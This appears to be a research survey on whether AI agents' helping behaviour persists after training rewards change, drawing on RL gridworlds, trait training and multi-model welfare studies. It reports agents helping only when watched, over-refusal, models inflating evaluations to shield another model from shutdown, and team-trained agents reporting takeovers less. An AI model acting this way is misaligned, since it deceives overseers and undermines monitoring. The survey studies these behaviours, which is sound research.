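A pure helper that is penalized for helping and gets no reward does better by idling whatever the leader does, much like a player in the prisoner's dilemma. It would have a lasting reason to help if opening the door also gave it something, such as a way to its own charging station. Franzmeyer and colleagues train helpers without external rewards by using the leader's range of choices as the training signal, but a designer could still switch off the calculation that produces this signal.

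### Slow to return

A helper that has stopped helping may not start again when the reward returns. In the Q-learning example, a single rewarded attempt just after the 22nd unrewarded one would raise the value of helping from −0.002 to about 0.09, enough to make the helper resume. But the helper must first make that attempt, which never happens without random actions and takes about 40 episodes on average when 5% of actions are random.

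In *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed this asymmetry on a large scale. Their agent, SpireZero, plays the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, whose developers regularly change the rules. One card used to provide energy whenever the agent played it, and the agent took it three quarters of the times it could. After an update, the card worked only in combination with others. The rate at which the agent took it halved within about 35 million decisions and soon reached zero.

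The researchers then restored the card's original rule. The agent turned the card down all 156 times the game offered it. With further training, it left the card alone for about 200 million decisions and took 400 to 500 million to return to half its former level. The recovery began only because the game occasionally put a copy in the agent's hand.

In the same study, the researchers made an agent take a whole family of related cards in half its training games, and it then began to choose them in the other games too. A designer could similarly restore the reward for helping and then make an agent that has stopped helping open doors in some episodes, so that it learns that helping is rewarded again.

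### Learning a new job

A helper may also later be trained on a different reward. If the new reward is a coin worth 0.6, and the helper has time either to take the coin or to help with the door, it should learn to take the coin. If it can do the new job and still help, the old behaviour may survive, or the new training may happen to erase it.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared two ways of teaching a trained network a new task. Supervised fine-tuning trains the network to reproduce given answers, while reinforcement learning rewards it for its own successful answers. They tested language models on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a simulated robot on picking up a can. At the same level of success on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the older abilities.

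The best predictor of forgetting was how far the network's behaviour on the new task had moved from its original behaviour, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ old probability × log(old probability / new probability)

In a small experiment, a network was given a handwritten digit and had to output any even digit if it was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. Reinforcement learning strengthened correct answers the network already tended to produce. Supervised examples could require a different correct answer, and so change the network more than necessary. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71% in the language models. Supervised examples chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

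These tests measured skills such as answering questions and opening drawers, so they don't show whether helping would persist in the same way. They also don't cover a new reward that penalises the old behaviour. Altmann and colleagues add that rewards can change unintentionally, for example when a sensor wears out or human evaluators change their standards.

### Helping only when someone checks

Suppose a designer checks a fraction q of episodes and rewards help only in those. If the helper can't tell which episodes these are, helping is worth q − 0.1 on average, so it should help whenever the designer checks more than 10% of episodes. If a light on the camera shows when the designer is checking, the helper can learn that helping is worth 0.9 with the light on and −0.1 with it off, so it learns to stop helping when the light goes off.

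If the light was always on in training, "help" and "help when the light is on" earned the same reward, so the reward can't determine which rule the network learned. Shah and colleagues make the same point with a thought experiment about two very capable AI systems that behave identically in training. One does its task as intended, while the other has a different goal but behaves well because it knows people might otherwise shut it down.

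### OpenAI's study of beneficial traits

In June 2026, OpenAI published *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, a study of how well good behaviour in language models persists under pressure. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used a language model to write realistic conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 domains. In one conversation, a user asks whether a medical study that the assistant cited earlier is real, and a good response withdraws the claim. Each conversation came with criteria for rewarding the response.

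These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning data, and the rest was standard. A comparison model had the same starting point and the same amount of computation, but only standard data. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 other tests, which covered topics such as deception, cheating on tasks and health advice. The average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements were statistically significant, and the model became significantly worse on three tests.

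The benefits also spread between domains. A model whose trait conversations all concerned health improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. For example, its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, they found no significant improvement on ten representative tests. Rewarding the traits significantly improved scores on seven of them.

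The trait-trained model changed partly by becoming more cautious. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. But on requests that neither model refused, it still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests.

The researchers tested resistance to adversarial prompts by telling both models to play a bad medical adviser. The comparison model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt to be a careful adviser raised both scores by about 0.09, so the trait-trained model had not become generally harder to steer.

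They also fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how much the scores changed.

| Test | Model without reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| Professional health questions | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour guidelines | −0.27 | −0.16 |

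The trait-trained model became almost as bad as the comparison model on health conversations, but the damage spread much less to its other behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that standard reinforcement learning might have given the same protection, since the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning.

The researchers also considered whether the model had simply learned to recognise tests. Sixteen of the 53 tests drew on data from real use of OpenAI's products, and the trait-trained model did better on 14 of them. But its average gain on those 16 was 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The real-use tests may have left less room for improvement, or the model may behave better when a situation looks like a test. The model also isn't told in real requests that nobody is watching, so these results can't show how it would behave if it believed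 that.

Jagadeesh and colleagues use "persistence" to mean resistance to pressure. They tested frozen models with adversarial prompts and tested others with harmful fine-tuning, which gave the models a new training target. They did not test what happens when the reward for the traits disappears and ordinary training continues. To test that, they could remove the 5% of trait data, continue training on standard data and measure how quickly the improvements fade. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), which they cite, comes closer to this test. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents explaining the reasons for good behaviour, and some of the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. Neither study trained a helper to make another agent succeed.

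### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained a pure helper, stopped its reward and then let it go on learning. The corridor with two doors would be enough for a first version. Researchers would train helpers with an other-only reward and a small penalty for pulling a lever, varying which door the leader needs. Before stopping the reward, they would use new layouts and a leader with false information to check that each helper responds to the leader's goal. Otherwise they might be measuring whether a fixed habit, such as opening the left door, persists.

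They would then copy each trained helper into several groups:

- one with frozen weights;
- one that keeps learning with its reward, to show the effect of extra training alone;
- one that keeps learning without the reward but still bears the cost;
- one that keeps learning with neither reward nor cost;
- one that learns from a new reward for collecting coins.

The researchers would train another set of helpers with a light that shows when help can earn a reward, and test them with the light on and off.

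The amount of earlier training should also vary, as it did in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022). Its simulated agent learned to press a lever for a reward over anywhere from 100 to 2,000 trials. The reward then stopped for 750 trials, after which the researchers measured how often the agent still pressed. The same design would show whether helpers trained for longer also keep helping for longer without reward, as the policy-gradient calculation predicts.

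Researchers would mainly measure how often the helper pulls the correct lever and how much better the leader does than it would alone. They should record both after every few opportunities to help, since a Q-learning helper could stop helping after 22 opportunities. Finally, they would restore the reward and count how many episodes each helper takes to start helping again, with and without episodes in which the program makes it pull the lever.

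## Helping among language-model agents

A gridworld helper starts with random actions and learns all its behaviour from its reward. A language-model agent, by contrast, first learns to predict huge amounts of human text, including many accounts of people helping one another and making sacrifices. Its developers then train it to assist users, and some also train copies of it to work in teams. Each stage can make the agent helpful towards other agents, even if nobody intended that.

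A leader that uses language can state its goal, so the helper has less to infer. The leader and the helper are often copies of one network that differ only in the text each is given. In that case, a training update that makes one copy more helpful makes the other more helpful too.

### Teachers that earn a student's score

The closest counterpart to a pure helper is a teacher model whose reward depends on a student model's success. In *WST* (2025), a weak teacher reads a problem and writes instructions for the student. The student answers several times with the instructions, and a program scores the answers. The teacher's reward is positive only if the student scores higher with the instructions than its average over ten answers without them.

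*Sherpa* (2026) extends this to a conversation. The teacher and the student exchange messages about a problem, and the student must then write a complete solution. The teacher's reward is the student's success rate with the conversation in its memory minus its success rate without the conversation. If the student succeeds in 70% of attempts after the tutoring and 40% without it, the reward is 0.3. This is a difference reward in which the default action is not to tutor. As before, the subtraction doesn't change which conversations the teacher learns to prefer, but here it also shows whether the tutoring helped.

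A teacher could also raise the student's score by giving away the answer. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) addresses this with a two-part reward for a teacher that is given the solution and only has to explain it. The first part is high if the student assigns a high probability to the correct solution after reading the explanation. The second part penalises steps that are probable to the teacher, which has seen the solution, but improbable to a student that has seen only the question. An explanation that merely stated the answer would score well on the first part but badly on the second.

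*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) likewise found that rewarding learning favours teaching over telling only if the test measures learning correctly. Its tutors practised with a single frozen student model, so they may have overfitted to that student's mistakes. Encouraging the student also earned them no reward unless it improved the answers.

Some teams have a similar arrangement without a teacher. In the sequential teams in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), each agent reads what the earlier ones wrote, and the last agent's answer determines the joint reward. The earlier agents can earn reward only through how the last one uses their text.

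### One reward for the whole team

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, trained teams in which every member receives the same reward. Training works as follows:

1. The program gives four copies of a small language model their own copies of a problem and limits how much text each may generate.
2. The agents work at the same time. Each can send messages to its teammates and decides for itself whether to read theirs. Nobody assigns roles.
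3. The team succeeds if at least one agent submits the correct answer. A failed team earns 0, and a successful one earns 1 − 0.25 × (share of the team's text allowance used).
4. Eight separate teams attempt the same problem, and the program calculates how far each team's reward lies above or below the average, in standard deviations.
5. Training makes all the text from above-average teams more probable and all the text from below-average teams less probable, whichever agent wrote it.

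Suppose two of the eight teams succeed, each using half its allowance. Each of them earns 0.875, and the average across all eight teams is 0.22. Everything the successful teams wrote then scores about +1.7, and everything the other teams wrote scores about −0.6. An agent that contributed nothing to a successful team gets the same credit as the one that found the answer. The method relies on useful messages appearing more often in successful teams than in failed ones.

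In one of the tasks, each agent holds a private number, and the team must produce a sorted list of all the numbers. An agent rewarded only for its own list would gain from reading the others' numbers but not from sending its own. Sending would slightly reduce its reward, because messages use up text. Jha, Faria and colleagues report that individual rewards created such a social dilemma and undermined cooperation.

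Larger teams make the task harder. If each number has a 95% chance of reaching a given agent, that agent gets all three of its teammates' numbers 86% of the time in a team of four, but all fifteen only 46% of the time in a team of sixteen. With eight agents, twice as many as in training, the teams with a shared reward solved over 25 times as many of these problems as the strongest alternative, which must therefore have solved fewer than 4%. In a second task, exploring a maze, any agent could succeed alone, and the trained teams beat the same number of independent agents by up to 9.4 percentage points.

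*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) used a collective reward on a larger scale. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. During training, the agents offered one another more help, and the share of runs in which they reviewed one another's work rose from 40% to 67%. On a test of advanced mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 39.0% as an organisation and 23.8% as a single agent. But a single agent that could write as much text as the whole organisation recovered about four fifths of the average gain across the tests, and the organisation's main advantage was speed.

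A shared reward can also increase help that lowers the helper's individual reward. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), an agent can make a query that reduces its own reward but may benefit its team. Agents queried more often when the team's reward had a larger weight, much as larger prosocial weights produce more cooperation in mixed-motive games. For one model, however, the extra queries never led to team success, because the information seldom reached the other agents.

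### Five models in seven settings

Most commercial models meet other agents without a designer having specified how much those agents should matter. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, November 2026) measured how five such models behave: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. In the paper, an agent has welfare regard if it considers the good or harm it may do to another agent that might have a welfare, and does so for the other's sake, not because the other is useful.

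The models took turns as the responder, which can help, and the recipient, which may need help. In most settings, each model was paired with every other model and with a copy of itself, usually 20 times each. The table gives one measure for each setting.

| Setting | What the responder could do | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Comfort a subagent after abusive comments on its code | Claude, 69% | Grok, 1% |
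| Coworker, job queue | Give up its own computing jobs so that the other agent's can run | Grok, 34% of jobs | Gemini, 16% of jobs |
| Coworker, software tests | Give the other agent computing capacity | Kimi, 98% | Claude, 36% |
| Coworker, purchasing | Give up an item so that the other agent can buy its whole list | Claude, 26% | GPT, 3% |
| Peer | Comfort or praise an agent that is stuck on a proof | Kimi, 30% | Grok, 0% |
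| Monitor | Intervene when one agent insults another | Grok, 97% | GPT, 24% |
| Researcher | Protect the model that is the subject of an experiment | Claude, 56% | Gemini, close to zero |

In the coworker and monitor settings, the researchers determined the result from logs of the responder's actions. In the other settings, language models judged the responder's messages and code. The judges in the manager setting didn't know which model had written a message, and in the peer setting, a message counted only if models from two companies agreed.

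In the researcher setting, a user asks the responder to build an experiment that might be bad for its subject, such as an impossible task designed to provoke signs of distress. Some responders refused, while others added a way for the subject to stop or a message afterwards explaining that the task had been rigged.

Claude had the highest average across all settings, at 38%, and the other models averaged 27% to 32%. This ranking depends heavily on the researcher setting, which supplies two of the nine measures in the average. Without those two, the averages calculated from the published figures are 38% for Gemini, 36% for Kimi, 34% for both Grok and Claude, and 24% for GPT. The researcher setting is also the least like the helper experiments, because the responder protects a model from harm instead of helping it reach a goal.

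The models also helped in different ways. Claude offered comfort more readily than resources, while GPT did the opposite. Grok never offered comfort in the peer setting, but it got stuck in a loop of posting that it was idle and hardly reacted to anything, so this result is not evidence that it withholds comfort.

### Cost, distress, size and family

Cassel and colleagues then varied the circumstances for Claude alone. As a monitor, Claude always intervened against insults if that left at most one other conversation unreviewed. It intervened 68% of the time when doing so left ten unreviewed, 48% at 30 and 18% at 200. These figures come from three of the six conversations tested. In the other three, Claude intervened at least 80% of the time however many others went unreviewed, so the smooth decline partly reflects the choice of conversations.

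In a version of the peer setting, Claude had just enough time to finish its own task when a message arrived from an agent working on a proof. The researchers wrote five versions of the message, with increasing distress. Claude replied to at most 1.3% of the messages in each of the first three versions, 94.7% in the fourth and 100% in the fifth. In the third version, the agent said that the proof wasn't working out and that it was regrouping. In the fourth, it said that it had been stuck for hours, was frustrated and doubted it could finish. The fourth version expressed both more distress and a greater need for help than the third, so a calm message reporting the same difficulty would be a useful comparison.

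Claude also expressed more concern about larger models. The researchers asked it to build experiments on 66 models with 0.27 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), giving no information about each model except its name. The rank correlation between model size and Claude's concern was 0.86, where 1 would mean that concern always rose with size. The models' scores on a general knowledge test did not help predict its concern once size was taken into account.

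On average across the settings, Claude showed regard for other Claude models 48% of the time and for models from other companies 36% of the time. To find out why, the researchers changed the recipient's label in the purchasing setting without changing the model behind it. The table shows how often Claude gave up an item.

| Recipient's actual model | Labelled as Claude | Labelled as GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
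| Claude | 59% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 26% |

Claude responded to the recipient's name rather than its behaviour. Gemini also favoured its own family, offering help with the proof to another Gemini in 60% of runs and to other models in 21%. But this favouritism isn't general. Grok gave less to other Groks, partly because Grok recipients seldom asked for anything. Claude's preference for its own name in the monitor setting almost disappeared when the researchers repeated the test.

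The wording of an agent's instructions can matter more than any of this. In both the software-test and purchasing settings, the responder could complete the recipient's whole list by giving up one or two items. On average, responders gave up the items in 81% of software-test sessions but only 12% of purchasing sessions. The purchasing instructions told the agent to complete its assigned task, while the software-test instructions told it to do what the situation called for. The settings differ in other ways, but a further experiment supports wording as the explanation. Claude gave almost every time when told that allocating capacity was part of its role, and almost never when told to make progress on its own service.

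### Why the regard is only apparent

Cassel and colleagues call what they measured *apparent* welfare regard because the behaviour can have causes other than concern for welfare. A manager may comfort a subagent to keep it working. In 91% of the runs where the manager offered comfort, it also told the subagent to ignore the insults, which is consistent with either concern for the subagent or a wish to keep it working. A model that adds a safeguard to an experiment may be avoiding anything that resembles harm, whether or not it treats the subject as something that can suffer. Sharing may also come from a general habit of helpfulness, or from an assumption that both agents are working towards the same goal.

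Claude may also help its copies because it regards them as part of itself, which isn't concern for another agent. In one session with another Claude, a summary of its reasoning read, "Since both parties are effectively me, I lean toward maximizing joint welfare". But the written reasoning may not reveal the real cause. In the purchasing setting, Claude usually cited efficiency to justify giving to recipients labelled as Claude, although efficiency was the same under every label.

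The recipients' distress was also partly staged, because the researchers instructed the subagents and the struggling peers to be open about how things were going. This gave the responders a clear signal to react to, but it doesn't show whether any recipient had a welfare to protect. The study measures how models treat one another, but doesn't establish what causes that treatment or whether it matters to the recipient.

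### Why an agent might give up its own score

In a 2026 incident, some OpenAI agents gave up their own task scores to benefit others, according to an investigation by the evaluator METR that Cassel and colleagues cite. In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), Or Rubin, who studies cooperation at Tel Aviv University, suggests three possible explanations: reward for group success in training, imitation of the cooperation in human text, and a trained tendency to go along with requests.

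Group reward can give an agent a reason to abandon its own task to help others. Suppose five agents each work on a task with a 30% chance of success, and each agent's reward is the number of correct answers in the group. One agent could abandon its task to find information that raises the other four agents' chances to 40%. On average, the group would lose 0.3 correct answers and gain 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, so every agent's expected reward, including the helper's, would rise from 1.5 to 1.6. If training rewarded each agent only for its own answer, the helper would lose 0.3 in expected reward and gain nothing.

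More generally, the sacrifice is worthwhile if four times the gain to each of the others exceeds the agent's own chance of success. In this example, an agent with a 90% chance should continue its own task. A frozen policy could keep making such sacrifices after the scoring became individual, for the same reason that a frozen helper keeps opening doors. OpenAI's beneficial-trait study found that rewarded behaviour spread to new domains, which makes it more plausible that habits from team training would spread too.

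The published experiments support part of this explanation. The teams in *s³* cooperated much better with a shared reward than with individual ones, although both kinds of team had learned from human text. But Jha, Faria and colleagues used small models, and they didn't test whether agents trained as a team would still sacrifice their own scores when scored individually.

If agents help because they imitate people, they should respond to the cues that move people, such as distress or kinship, even before any team training and when helping earns nothing. Claude's replies to a demoralised stranger and its preference for its own name fit this prediction. So do the explanatory messages after rigged experiments, which resemble the debriefings that human participants receive. But all five models learned from human text, and the share of runs in which they comforted subagents ranged from 1% to 69%.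 Imitation alone doesn't explain that range, so later training must matter too.

If agents help out of compliance, their sacrifices should follow requests, even requests for sacrifices that help nobody. Requests mattered in the job queue. Grok recipients asked for resources in 23% of runs and received 10% of the responder's jobs on average, while recipients that nearly always asked received 21% to 28%. But requests weren't enough. In the software-test setting, every type of recipient asked Claude for capacity in at least 80% of sessions, yet Claude's rate of giving ranged from 15% to 75%. Requests also weren't necessary, since Claude answered nearly all the distressed messages about the proof, which contained no request.

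Comparing finished commercial models can't separate the three explanations, because their training differs in many ways at once. A better experiment would start with one model and train some copies for their own scores and others for the group's total, on the same tasks. All of them would then work under individual scoring, in situations where the explanations make different predictions:

| Test | Group reward predicts | Imitation predicts | Compliance predicts |
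|---|---|---|---|
| Copies trained only for their own scores | Little sacrifice | Sacrifice much as before | Sacrifice when another agent asks |
| Nobody asks, but giving up would help four others | Sacrifice | Sacrifice if the scene resembles human stories of it | No sacrifice |
| An agent asks for a sacrifice that helps nobody | No sacrifice | Sacrifice if the request is moving enough | Sacrifice |
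| The number of agents that would benefit rises | More sacrifice | More only if people would also give more | No change |

The causes can also combine. A model may learn the idea of sacrifice from human text, a request may prompt it to make one, and group reward may strengthen the habit if the sacrifice raises the group's score. The experiment should therefore vary the benefit, the request and the emotional wording separately, and measure how much each contributes.

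### Help for bad ends

An agent that is good at helping other agents can also help them do harm. Developers increasingly use one model to check another's work, and a monitor inclined to help the model it checks may overlook that model's misconduct. Cassel and colleagues cite experiments by Potter and colleagues in which all eight models tested acted to protect another model from being shut down, for instance by inflating its evaluation. Cassel and colleagues also warn about favouritism between model families. If a bank's agent offered better terms to agents of its own family, customers who used other models would get worse terms.

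Team training may make an agent less willing to report its teammates. Zarov and colleagues tested their organisations in simulated scenarios involving a takeover, a cyberattack and a doctored safety report. Throughout training, no agent seized control from humans or joined the cyberattack, and at least 99% of the agents playing engineers refused to sign the safety report. But as training went on, the agents became less likely to alert humans to the takeover or the cyberattack. Reporting of the doctoring also fell for a time but then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training did not reward it, and they plan to test the effect of rewarding it.
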